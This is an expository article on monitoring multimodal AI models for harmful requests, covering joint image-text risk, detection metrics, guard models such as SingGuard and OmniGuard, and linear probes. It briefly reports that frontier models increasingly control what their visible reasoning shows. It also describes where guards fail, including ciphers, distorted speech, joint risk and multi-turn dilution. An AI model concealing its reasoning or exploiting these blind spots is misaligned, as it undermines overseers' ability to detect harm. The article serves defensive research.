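# Runtime monitoring and adversarial testing of multimodal AI models

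## How multimodal models combine inputs, and how detection is measured

A multimodal model is an AI model that processes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio, video or the contents of a computer screen. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal, and people routinely give them photographs, recordings and documents along with a written request. Some of these requests are harmful as written, while others are harmful only when combined with the accompanying material.

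Developers and outside researchers look for such risks in three main ways. A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, internal states, outputs or actions while the model is in use, and flags or stops what looks dangerous. A counterfactual test changes one element of an input, such as the photograph, keeps the rest the same, and records whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. An adversarial test suite is a structured collection of hostile or difficult cases that testers run to measure how often the model gives a harmful result.

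### Joint risk

Whether a request is dangerous can depend on the image and the text together. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a photograph of fresh or spoiled food and a request to describe it or explain how to serve it. Of the four combinations, only asking how to serve the spoiled food is dangerous, because a helpful answer could make someone ill. A rule based only on the photograph must treat both requests about the spoiled food the same, so it either blocks a harmless description or allows the dangerous request. A rule based only on the text must treat both serving requests the same, so it either blocks the harmless one or allows the dangerous one.

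Joint risk is risk that arises from a combination of inputs that are each harmless alone. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) collects everyday examples, such as whether a plate of food is suitable for someone with a peanut allergy, or whether it is all right to stand behind a railing at the edge of a drop. The second question becomes dangerous when "behind" is changed to "beyond". Whether an input is harmless alone is a human judgement, and not always an obvious one. The researchers kept an example only if two annotators agreed that the picture and the text were each benign.

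The idea goes back at least to *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), a benchmark that paired one image with one text. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) extends it to sets of images that are benign individually but imply something harmful together, and *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) extends it to requests that mix text, images, audio and video.

Joint risk differs from harm carried by a single modality. In single-modality cases, a user may ask for something plainly dangerous and attach an irrelevant picture, or type a bland instruction and put the harmful content in the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates these cases from joint risk in its choice of tests, because a system that checks each input separately could in principle catch single-modality harm but not joint risk. In practice, even single-modality harm can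 be missed when it is surrounded by a lot of innocent material. *Multi2AV-Safety* treats this "diluted harm" as a separate problem and trains a detector so that benign context does not substantially lower the risk it assigns to the one harmful input.

Models that operate a computer or a robot can also do harm when nothing is wrong with their inputs. For example, a model asked to tidy a folder might delete the only copy of a document. Inspecting the request would not reveal this, so a monitor has to check the model's actions.

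Researchers at Apple tested how well eleven models recognise joint risk, using 8,187 image-text combinations. Accuracy was above 90% when one modality gave a clear signal, but between 20% and 55% when the right label depended on reading the two together. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified the image and the text correctly when it judged each separately, so those errors came from combining the two. The models included Gemini 1.5, from 2024, and the exact figures apply to that generation.

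### From pixels and sound to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In every layer, attention lets each position take in information from other positions. A position's vector after a given layer is its internal state at that layer. The last position's state after the final layer determines the next token. Pictures and sounds have to enter this same sequence, which can be done in several ways.

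The most common design has three parts. An encoder network turns pixels or sound into vectors describing their content. A projector, usually small, converts those vectors into the form the language model takes, and the language model processes them alongside the text. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, whose projector compresses each two-by-two block of the encoder's output into a single visual token. The team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts together on about a trillion. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio encoder that produces 6.25 tokens per second, so a ten-second recording takes up about as much of the input sequence as a short paragraph.

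Other designers turn images and sound into discrete codes and add these to the model's vocabulary alongside the words. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a family of open Swiss models, replaces every block of 16 × 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes. An image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a second of audio becomes 40. The developers convert the training data beforehand, and no encoder runs inside the model. Apertus began as a text model and learned the other modalities afterwards.

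A model can also be trained on several modalities from the start without an encoder, as Google DeepMind did with its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters feeds raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model, whereas larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter encoder. Raw audio goes in the same way, in 40-millisecond slices.

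### Where the modalities meet

Fusion is where and how a model combines information from different modalities. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*. In late fusion, shallow projectors attach ready-made encoders to a frozen language model. Mid-fusion keeps the encoders but feeds their output to a backbone that processes the modalities jointly. An and colleagues put Qwen3-VL in this group, which also adds visual features directly to the first three layers of its language model. Early fusion has no independent encoders, and all inputs enter one shared space from the start. Usage varies, and *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) distinguishes only early and late fusion. It reports that early fusion did better at equal total size, but that with a vision encoder of fixed size, the gap narrowed as the text model grew.

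The evidence so far suggests that picture and text mostly don't interact in the first layers of early-fusion models, although the design allows it, so early fusion may help less than expected in detecting joint risk. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, fed 1,000 speech recordings to Gemma 4 12B, changed the accompanying text and image, and compared the model's internal states at the audio positions. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the states stayed well above 0.9 through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, whatever the context, and diverged only after that.

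A second experiment tested whether the early separation reduces accuracy. Harwath and colleagues took 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound, ran each modality through the lower layers in isolation, then joined the resulting states and ran the remaining layers. Accuracy stayed near its normal 40.4% when the states were joined anywhere up to about layer 12, but fell to chance (25%) when they were joined much later. The early layers had become encoders without being designed to. Another encoder-free model, Inkling-Small, behaved differently in its higher layers. The states at its image and audio positions hardly changed with context at any depth, and the combined information appeared mainly at the marker tokens between modalities.

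Two models are a small sample, but a monitor that reads internal states can evidently miss joint risk by reading the wrong layer or position, even if the model's architecture allows the inputs to mix everywhere.

### Causal masking and the order of inputs

For position there is also a hard constraint. Language models generate text from left to right, and their attention normally runs only backwards, so that no position can draw on a later one. This is causal masking. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write it for a sequence of image tokens followed by text tokens:

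$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

The product $QK^{\top}$, scaled using the vector size $d$, measures how relevant each position $j$ is to each position $i$. The softmax turns these values into weights for combining the information in $V$. Adding minus infinity to an entry before the softmax makes its weight exactly zero.

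If the photograph of spoiled food comes before the request, the mask stops the image tokens from drawing on the request in any layer. The states at the image positions are therefore the same whether the user asks to serve the dish or to describe it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed by swapping prompts that these states do not change at all. A token in the middle of the request can draw on the photograph and the words so far. As Zhang and colleagues also point out, the last token of the prompt is the first position where the whole image and the whole request are both available.

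Some models, such as those in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), relax the causal mask by letting the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions. The causal rule still applies elsewhere, so image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes later. They can attend to earlier text, so a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the sequence, does affect the image states. The standard layout for Gemma 4 12B is text, then image, then audio, so its image tokens can draw on the text but not the audio, and only the end of the sequence can draw on all three.

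*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested putting the question before the image in five open models. The image states shifted towards what the question was about, but answers got worse. On NaturalBench, a visual question-answering test that gives credit only when a model gets a whole group of related questions right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the image first and 27.0% with the question first. Three other models also lost accuracy, while Gemma 3 27B showed practically no loss. This seems to happen because hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the position that produces the answer, which then attends little to the question. Repeating the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss. That arrangement would presumably also give a monitor image states that reflect the request, but the experiment measured accuracy, not safety.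 Most developers recommend putting the image first, and for models used that way a monitor should look at the end of the prompt.

### Measuring detection

Most monitors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A common procedure, which Zhang and colleagues follow, is to score a set of harmless cases and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. This fixes the false-positive rate at about 5%, provided that harmless requests in real use resemble those in the set.

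The same trade-off applies to models that refuse requests themselves, even though they have no explicit threshold. When the Apple researchers reworded the instructions to Gemini 1.5, the share of borderline requests it blocked unnecessarily fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but the share of unsafe content it refused also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on how common harmful requests are, so an operator can't calculate it from recall and the false-positive rate alone. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor would flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

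| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, which is about 8%. With $p$ for the share of harmful requests, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

The same monitor would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, solely because the mixture is different. In the million-request example, precision would drop below 2% at the 5% false-positive rate of the procedure above. For half of all flags to be right at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. A monitor that looks excellent in a paper can therefore be unusable for automatic blocking, though it may still serve to select cases for a closer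 check.

Researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common harm is. But it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms for any busy service.

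For a monitor meant to run on live traffic, recall at a stated low false-positive rate is a more useful figure than AUROC, because two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at that rate. A monitor that scores half of the harmful cases above every harmless one and scatters the other half at random among the harmless has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a monitor that spreads all the harmful cases evenly over the upper half of the harmless range. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first catches about half of the harmful cases and the second catches 2%.

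## Guard models that read inputs and outputs

A guard model is a separate model that reads another model's inputs or outputs and checks whether they break a safety policy. Most of the recent guards are multimodal language models, usually with 2 to 12 billion parameters, that developers have fine-tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe. A guard needs only the other model's inputs or outputs, so an operator can use one with a model whose internals are inaccessible, and can replace the guard without retraining that model.

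Developers usually report a guard's performance as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1, like precision, depends on how common harm is. The monitor in the million-request example would have an F1 of 94% on a test set that is half harmful, but 15% on the live traffic. F1 is fine for comparing guards on the same test set, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a guard will raise in use.

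### One check, step by step

SingGuard, a family of guards from the Chinese company Ant Group, works in a way that is easy to follow. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, write the content to be checked as $x = (q, I, a)$, where $q$ is the user's request, $I$ is any images and $a$ is the assistant's response, if there is one yet. The policy $P$ is a list of rules in ordinary language. The guard maps the two to a verdict $y$, an optional explanation $z$ and a category $c$, which is the title of the broken rule:

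$$f(x, P) \to (y, z, c)$$

Suppose a user sends the photograph of spoiled food and asks how to serve it, and the policy has one rule against advice that could make someone ill and another against help with weapons. A full check has five steps:

1. The operator's software puts the instructions, the policy, the photograph and the request into one input. The photograph goes in as visual tokens, not as a description.
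2. The guard gives a provisional verdict in one word, "safe" or "unsafe".
3. It summarises the content, including how the image and the text relate to each other.
4. It goes through the rules one at a time and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable, with the evidence. Here the illness rule is a hit and the weapons rule is not applicable.
5. It gives its final answer, which is either the title of the broken rule or "safe". It should answer "safe" only if no rule in the policy is a hit.

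This takes 7.28 seconds per case on average, too long for most chat services. In a fast mode the guard gives only the verdict and the category, which takes 0.43 seconds. A hybrid mode uses the probabilities that the guard assigns to the two possible first words. For a first word $y_0$, its confidence is

$$s(y_0) = \frac{p(y_0)}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If $s$ reaches a threshold set by the operator, the check stops. Otherwise, the guard continues with the full reasoning. The hybrid mode averages 0.67 seconds, so the guard probably reasons at length in fewer than a tenth of cases. Accuracy is almost the same as in the slow mode. The time saving depends on the confidence being reliable, and Bai and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable on traffic unlike the training data.

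A guard can also check the main model's response, which is a different task from checking the request. If the model refused a harmful request, the response is fine. A bland response such as "yes, go ahead" can be dangerous because of the question before it. Some guards are much worse at checking responses than requests. On MMDS, a set of dialogues with separate labels for requests and responses, Bai and colleagues measured an F1 of 56.5% on requests and 23.3% on responses for GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a 2025 guard that reasons before it answers. SingGuard-8B scored 98.5% and 89.6%.

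The explanation helps a human reviewer, but it may not be the real reason for the verdict. SingGuard outputs an initial verdict as its first word, before any reasoning, and after ordinary training the reasoning can simply justify that verdict. The developers therefore added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and excluded the first word from the updates. This makes it easier for the reasoning to correct a wrong initial verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the written reasons determined the final one.

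### Captions and transcripts, or the raw image and sound

An operator who already has a good text guard may prefer to keep it and convert each image into a caption and each recording into a transcript. But a captioning model normally describes an image without access to the policy, so the caption can omit details the guard needs. "A plate of chicken and rice" is a fair caption for the spoiled food, but it doesn't mention the spoilage. A transcript keeps the words of a recording but loses the tone of voice, the speaker's apparent age and any background sounds.

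*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares its own guard, which reads the images, with three text guards that were given captions written by Qwen3-VL-8B. On a test set of image-based jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), the guard that read the images had an F1 of 92.4%, against 88.9% for the best text guard. The gap can't be attributed to the captions alone, because the guards had different training. A cleaner test would give the same guard the captions in one run and the images in another.

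Ignoring a modality altogether hurts detection far more. On the mixed-input attacks in *Multi2AV-Safety*, two text guards that received only the text had recall rates of 35.5% and 32.1%. SingGuard-4B, which also received the images, reached 59.6%.

Guards that take raw inputs have weaknesses of their own. The guard from Xiang and colleagues scored slightly lower than a specialist text guard on text-only cases, with an F1 of 88.1% against 90.2%. A guard that accepts images may also be unable to judge them without accompanying text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) was designed for conversations about images. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave it images with no conversation in *OMNIGUARD*, and it labelled them all safe.

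When a guard reads raw inputs, an attacker can also tamper with the signal. GuardReasoner-Omni, a guard for all four modalities, caught 85.9% of the direct attacks in *Multi2AV-Safety* but only 50.0% of those that used optimised text or distorted speech. Transcribing the speech first might remove some of the distortion, but the distortion might also cause errors in the transcript.

### Policies supplied at run time

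Most guards learn a fixed list of categories in training. A medical service and a children's game need different rules, but a guard trained on one set tends to keep applying it even when the prompt gives different ones. Bai and colleagues therefore trained SingGuard on the same content under different policies. They removed, merged and reworded rules, added exemptions or widened the rules' scope, and relabelled the content after each change. The training data comprised about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones, and more than a million of these samples included written reasoning.

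A set of 2,000 cases, split into four equal groups, tests whether a guard model follows the policy in force. In one group, the operator has removed a rule from the default policy, so content that the rule prohibited is now acceptable. SingGuard in its slow mode averaged 74.15% accuracy, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without guard training.

| Default policy | Policy in force | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
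|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe, under a new rule | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe, under a new rule | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

All of the improvement is in the two groups where the right answer is "unsafe". Across those groups, recall was 45.2% for the general model and 66.4% for SingGuard. SingGuard did slightly worse in the other two groups, with a false-positive rate of 18.1%, compared with 15.9% for the general model. So the training made the guard much better at enforcing new prohibitions but no better at dropping old ones. Even when given a new rule, SingGuard missed 43% of the violations that its default policy would have allowed, so operators should test a new rule before relying on it.

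Under this scheme, content that no active rule covers counts as safe. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assume that any list of rules will be incomplete. They trained their guard on 87,000 samples, split almost equally between text, images, and text with images, and randomly deleted categories from the policy it was given. When the right category was missing, the guard earned a reward for recognising that no listed category fitted, and a further reward for proposing a name close in meaning to that of the deleted category.

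In the test, Yu and colleagues deleted half the categories from each of seven sets. ProGuard-7B recognised harmful cases that no longer fitted any category with an F1 of 57% to 68%, depending on the set. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15% and 43%, because it tended to force such cases into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard was much less successful at naming the missing risk. Its average scores for closeness to the right name ranged from 6 to 33 out of 100. It can help alert a reviewer to a new kind of harm, but the reviewer will usually have to identify it.

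### One guard for text, images, audio and video

Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard, a guard model that accepts all four modalities. They collected more than 210,000 labelled samples and had larger models write an explanation for each label. They then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to produce the verdict, the categories and the explanation. The larger models had the correct label when they wrote each explanation, so OmniGuard learned from justifications of known answers. Adding the explanations still raised the 7B guard's average F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points in each modality, compared with training on the labels alone.

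Average F1 was 77.2% on text, about 75% on images and 81.4% on video, but 65.8% on audio. Within audio, F1 was only 43.7% on a set of real toxic speech, compared with 87.8% on written requests that the researchers had converted to synthetic speech. Clean synthetic speech is therefore probably a poor substitute for real recordings.

A guard model that accepts every modality can still miss joint risk. To address this, Bai and colleagues made training examples that split a harmful intent between an image and a text so that each looked harmless. On their own set of attacks, which includes cases made the same way, SingGuard-8B had a recall of 91.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B had 26.9%.

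PerceptGuard, the detector from *Multi2AV-Safety*, has the relation between the parts and the whole built into its training objective. During training, the guard scores the complete request and each input separately. Write $r_J$ for the risk score of the whole, $r_i$ for that of input $i$, and $r_h$ for that of the harmful input when there is exactly one. The training penalises the guard whenever it breaks the condition that applies:

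$$
\begin{aligned}
r_J &\ge \max_i r_i + 0.2 && \text{(harmless inputs, harmful together)}\\
r_J &\ge r_h - 0.05 && \text{(one harmful input among harmless ones)}\\
r_J &\le \max_i r_i + 0.05 && \text{(harmless inputs, harmless together)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition makes the guard rate a joint risk as clearly worse than any of its parts. The second keeps it from underrating diluted harm, and the third keeps it from flagging inputs just because they are combined. PerceptGuard also learns to write explanations and recognise the type of attack. In use, it reads the whole request once and outputs a score, writing an explanation only on demand.

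PerceptGuard caught 86.1% of the harmful requests in the Multi2AV-Safety test set, compared with 71.5% for GuardReasoner-Omni. When trained only on ordinary safety labels, PerceptGuard caught 71.4%. Adding the three conditions raised this to 76.2%, training it to write explanations raised it to 82.2%, and training it to recognize the attack types raised it to 86.1%. Learning to write explanations therefore helped more than the conditions did, even though the guard doesn't write explanations when it gives its verdict.

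PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless multimodal requests, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni, so the gain did not come from flagging everything. But 8.6% is still high for live traffic. If one request in a thousand were harmful, only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

### Conversations with many turns

A user can also spread harmful intent over a conversation so that no single message reveals it, and a guard that sees only the latest message will miss it. Huang and colleagues (2026) developed LLaVAShield for multimodal conversations in which the intent is hidden across several turns, builds up gradually, or appears only when an image and a text are read together. They also created MMDS, a dataset of 4,484 dialogues.

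Bai and colleagues measured LLaVAShield's F1 on MMDS at 99.1% on the user's side and 96.5% on the assistant's, higher than any other guard they tested, including SingGuard. The comparison favours LLaVAShield because MMDS is its own benchmark. Its average F1 across eight multimodal tests was 88.4%, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, measured an average of only 68.6% for the same guard on seven tests.

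The two teams obtained similar scores on the tests they shared, so their results differ mainly because they chose different tests. Some of the eight tests used by Bai and colleagues contain only harmful cases, so a guard that flags everything would get a perfect score on them. On a set of about 40,700 single images, LLaVAShield caught 99.2% of the harmful ones with a precision of 34.4%, and it also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones. Many of those harmless images were deliberately borderline, such as medical or artistic pictures, but a service that handles both conversations and single images still could not use this guard for everything.

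### Guards that read the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a model that works out how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, then advises the user to call a professional. A guard that reads only the question and the answer would miss the harmful reasoning. A text guard that reads the reasoning may still fail to identify the box, because only the photograph shows what kind it is.

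GuardTrace-VL is a guard model that reads the image, the question, the reasoning and the answer together. It was trained in three stages from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model. The first stage used about 4,600 cases to which three larger models had given the same label. The second used about 4,950 cases on which those models had split two to one, and trained the guard to prefer the majority's analysis over the minority's. The third used about 1,000 difficult cases, including 287 to which the three models had each given a different label and human experts had assigned the final one.

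On the researchers' own test set of 2,000 cases, GuardTrace-VL had an average F1 of 93.10%, compared with 88.86% for GPT-5, which had instructions but no special training, and 79.55% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Half the test questions came from sources that the training data did not use. GuardTrace-VL led GPT-5 by about 5 to 6.5 points on those questions and by 2 to 3 points on the rest, so it had not simply memorised the type of question. However, it had learned the researchers' labelling standard, which counts "potentially harmful" as harmful, from thousands of examples, while GPT-5 had to apply the standard from a description. This difference probably explains some of the lead, but it is hard to say how much.

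A guard like this depends on the reasoning being visible and complete, which is becoming less safe to assume. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Harmful reasoning is still worth flagging when it appears, but a harmless-looking trace is now weaker evidence that nothing harmful went on.

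### When guards disagree

Guards often give different verdicts on the same case, which is a problem because developers use them to label training data for new guards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made use of this disagreement by running three guards on several hundred thousand requests and responses. One guard had three possible verdicts (safe, controversial or unsafe) and the other two had only safe and unsafe, which gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations. The researchers checked how often each combination corresponded to an unsafe label in existing datasets, and grouped the twelve into five levels, from agreed safe to agreed unsafe. The resulting dataset has 1.5 million instances, including images labelled by other models.

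SafeAtlas Guard, trained on this data, outputs one of the five levels and a risk score from 0 to 100. Its 8B version averaged an F1 of 79.7% on seven external multimodal tests. The best previous guard in the comparison averaged 75.6%, ProGuard-7B averaged 74.1%, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 45.1%.

The researchers also trained small add-on classifiers to predict the verdicts of each of the three original guards. The predictions were correct in 81% to 90% of cases. If the guards had disagreed only through random error, the classifiers could not have predicted their verdicts so well. The guards seem to apply consistently different standards, so an operator's choice of guard determines which standard is applied.

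When annotators assigned one of the five levels to each of 600 cases, the original labels matched the most common human choice only 52.5% of the time. The guard trained on those labels matched it 59.8% of the time and was within one level in 91.7% of cases. For pairs whose risk scores differed by 50 points or more, people agreed with the guard about which was riskier 96.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 34.4% when the scores differed by less than 5 points, partly because the annotators could call a tie. An operator can reasonably use such scores to send the riskiest cases to a reviewer first, but should not rely on differences of a few points.

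### Safety, utility and reliability

A guard can catch nearly all harmful requests by flagging almost everything. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, therefore score guards in three ways, using about 184,000 samples from 37 sources. The safety score measures how well a guard detects ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks. The utility score is its accuracy on harmless everyday questions. The reliability score is 100% minus the false-positive rate on two sets of harmless inputs, which are designed to show whether a guard reaches its verdicts for bad reasons.

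The first of these sets combines harmless pictures, recordings and videos with harmless instructions that use wording common in jailbreaks, so a guard that flags them is reacting to the phrasing. The second takes existing test cases and replaces the content with a blank image, silence, an empty video or a repeated filler word. Nothing harmful is left, so a guard that still outputs "unsafe" can't be responding to the content.

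The table gives the scores of six of the fifteen models tested. "General" means a multimodal model that received only instructions for the task.

| Model | Utility | Safety, ordinary | Safety, jailbreaks | Reliability, wording | Reliability, blanked content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 98.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (general) | 94.0 | 79.3 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 95.4 |
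| Qwen3-Omni-30B after guard training | 95.0 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 65.3 | 87.0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 99.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 97.0 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 34.5 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 11.7 | 12.8 |

A safety score alone is not enough to judge a model. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smallest model, detected ordinary harm better than OmniGuard-7B, but only because it flagged almost anything, including 99% of the cases with a blanked image. The best model overall was MiMo-V2.5, a general model with 311 billion parameters. A large general model can evidently do this work without special training, though running one on every request would cost far more than running a small guard.

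Guard training improved harm detection but made the verdicts less reliable. After training, Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 21 points higher on jailbreaks, but it flagged 49% of the cases with a blanked image, up from 19%. MiniCPM-o 4.5, another general model, flagged none of the silent recordings before training and 96% of them afterwards. The training data came from the same collection as the test, in which only 22% of the samples are harmless. That imbalance may have trained the models to label uncertain cases "unsafe".

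The overall ranking uses the geometric mean of the three scores, which puts OmniGuard-7B third with 86.0. That rank is high for a guard with a safety score of only 67.1. Its weakness is most obvious on joint risk. On the image-text pairs from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, it caught 8% of the harmful cases, compared with an average of 39% across all fifteen models. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 73%, but it also flagged 74% of the harmless image questions with suspicious wording, so its high recall may come more from flagging too much in general than from recognizing when an image and text are harmful together.

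Average recall was also low, at 41%, on requests written in codes or ciphers, and OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni caught none of them. Four of the best models averaged 90% accuracy on clear-cut categories such as illegal activity, but only 73% on unlicensed professional advice and 55% on sensitive topics such as politics. People also disagree about the right verdict in those two areas.

### Modalities left out of training

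New kinds of input often arrive before there is safety data for them, so a guard may need to apply what it has learned to a modality missing from its training. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training OmniGuard four times, leaving out a different modality each time. Leaving out text lowered F1 on text from 88.1% to 84.7%. F1 fell by 1.5 points for images and 2.3 points for video when those were left out, and it did not fall for audio. The underlying model could already understand all four modalities, and apparently it did not need to learn what counts as harmful separately for each one.

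Wang, Chen and colleagues report less encouraging results. They trained two guards on text, images and audio, then tested them on requests made up of video alone. Recall rose from 13% to 46% for one guard and from 15% to 51% for the other, so some of the training carried over to video. But both guards caught more than 90% of harmful requests in each modality they had trained on.

OmniGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught only 26% and 8% of these requests, even though both were trained on harmful videos. This may be because the video in this test carries the whole harmful request, while much of the available training material consists of clips that simply show something harmful. When text accompanied the video, the two guards trained without video caught 92% and 93% of the requests.

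## Probes that read the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of the model it protects. The simplest kind has only a few thousand parameters. Because a probe works from the protected model's own states, it avoids two problems with guard models, which process the whole input a second time and may interpret an image differently from the model they protect.

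### Building a linear probe

A developer who wanted a probe for requests such as the one about serving spoiled food could build it in four steps:

1. Collect requests with their images, and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run each request through the model and record the state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, often the last position of the prompt in a middle layer.
3. Fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$ is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
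4. Score a separate set of harmless requests, and set the threshold $\tau$ at a chosen percentile of their scores.

The fitting method is usually logistic regression. It converts each score into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and finds the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - \sigma(s_i)) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If the state is a list of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters. In use, it flags a request when $s(x) > \tau$.

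The developer needs more harmless examples to set the threshold at a higher percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, only one request in a set of 1,000 lies above the threshold, so the threshold's exact value depends largely on chance.

Some developers set a probe's threshold by weighing different kinds of error against each other. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security.

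Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its internal states anyway. The only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic, which for a linear probe is one multiplication per number in the state. Kramár and colleagues put the compute for their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that needed to use a language model as the classifier. A probe on the prompt also classifies the request before the model has produced a word, so the operator saves the compute needed to answer any request it blocks.

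A probe's high test score doesn't show that the model itself relies on the information the probe has found. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on construction sites, makes this point about its own probes. The researchers trained one on 355 pairs of images, keeping each pair together in either the training or the test data so that the probe couldn't score well by recognising a scene from the training data.

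### Signs of a coming refusal

Models that have learned to refuse harmful requests often show signs of a refusal in their middle layers, before they produce any text. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a detector on this for vision-language models, which take images and text. It needs no training. The researchers listed about 20 words that are typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". They then took the state at the last position in each layer and multiplied it by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next word. This gives a vector $v_l$ with one value for every word in the vocabulary. The refusal signal at layer $l$ is the cosine similarity

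$$F_l = \frac{v_l \cdot r}{\lVert v_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

where $r$ has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word. Six harmful and six harmless examples were enough to choose the layers. The researchers kept the range in which the two groups differed more than they did in the final layer, and the detector's score adds up the signal over that range.

Across four tests, the average AUROC was 0.92 for LLaVA-1.6, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL, all models from before 2025. Images made those models easier to attack, possibly because the refusal signal peaked in later layers when a jailbreak included a generated image than when it was text-only. Attacks with a late peak succeeded more often.

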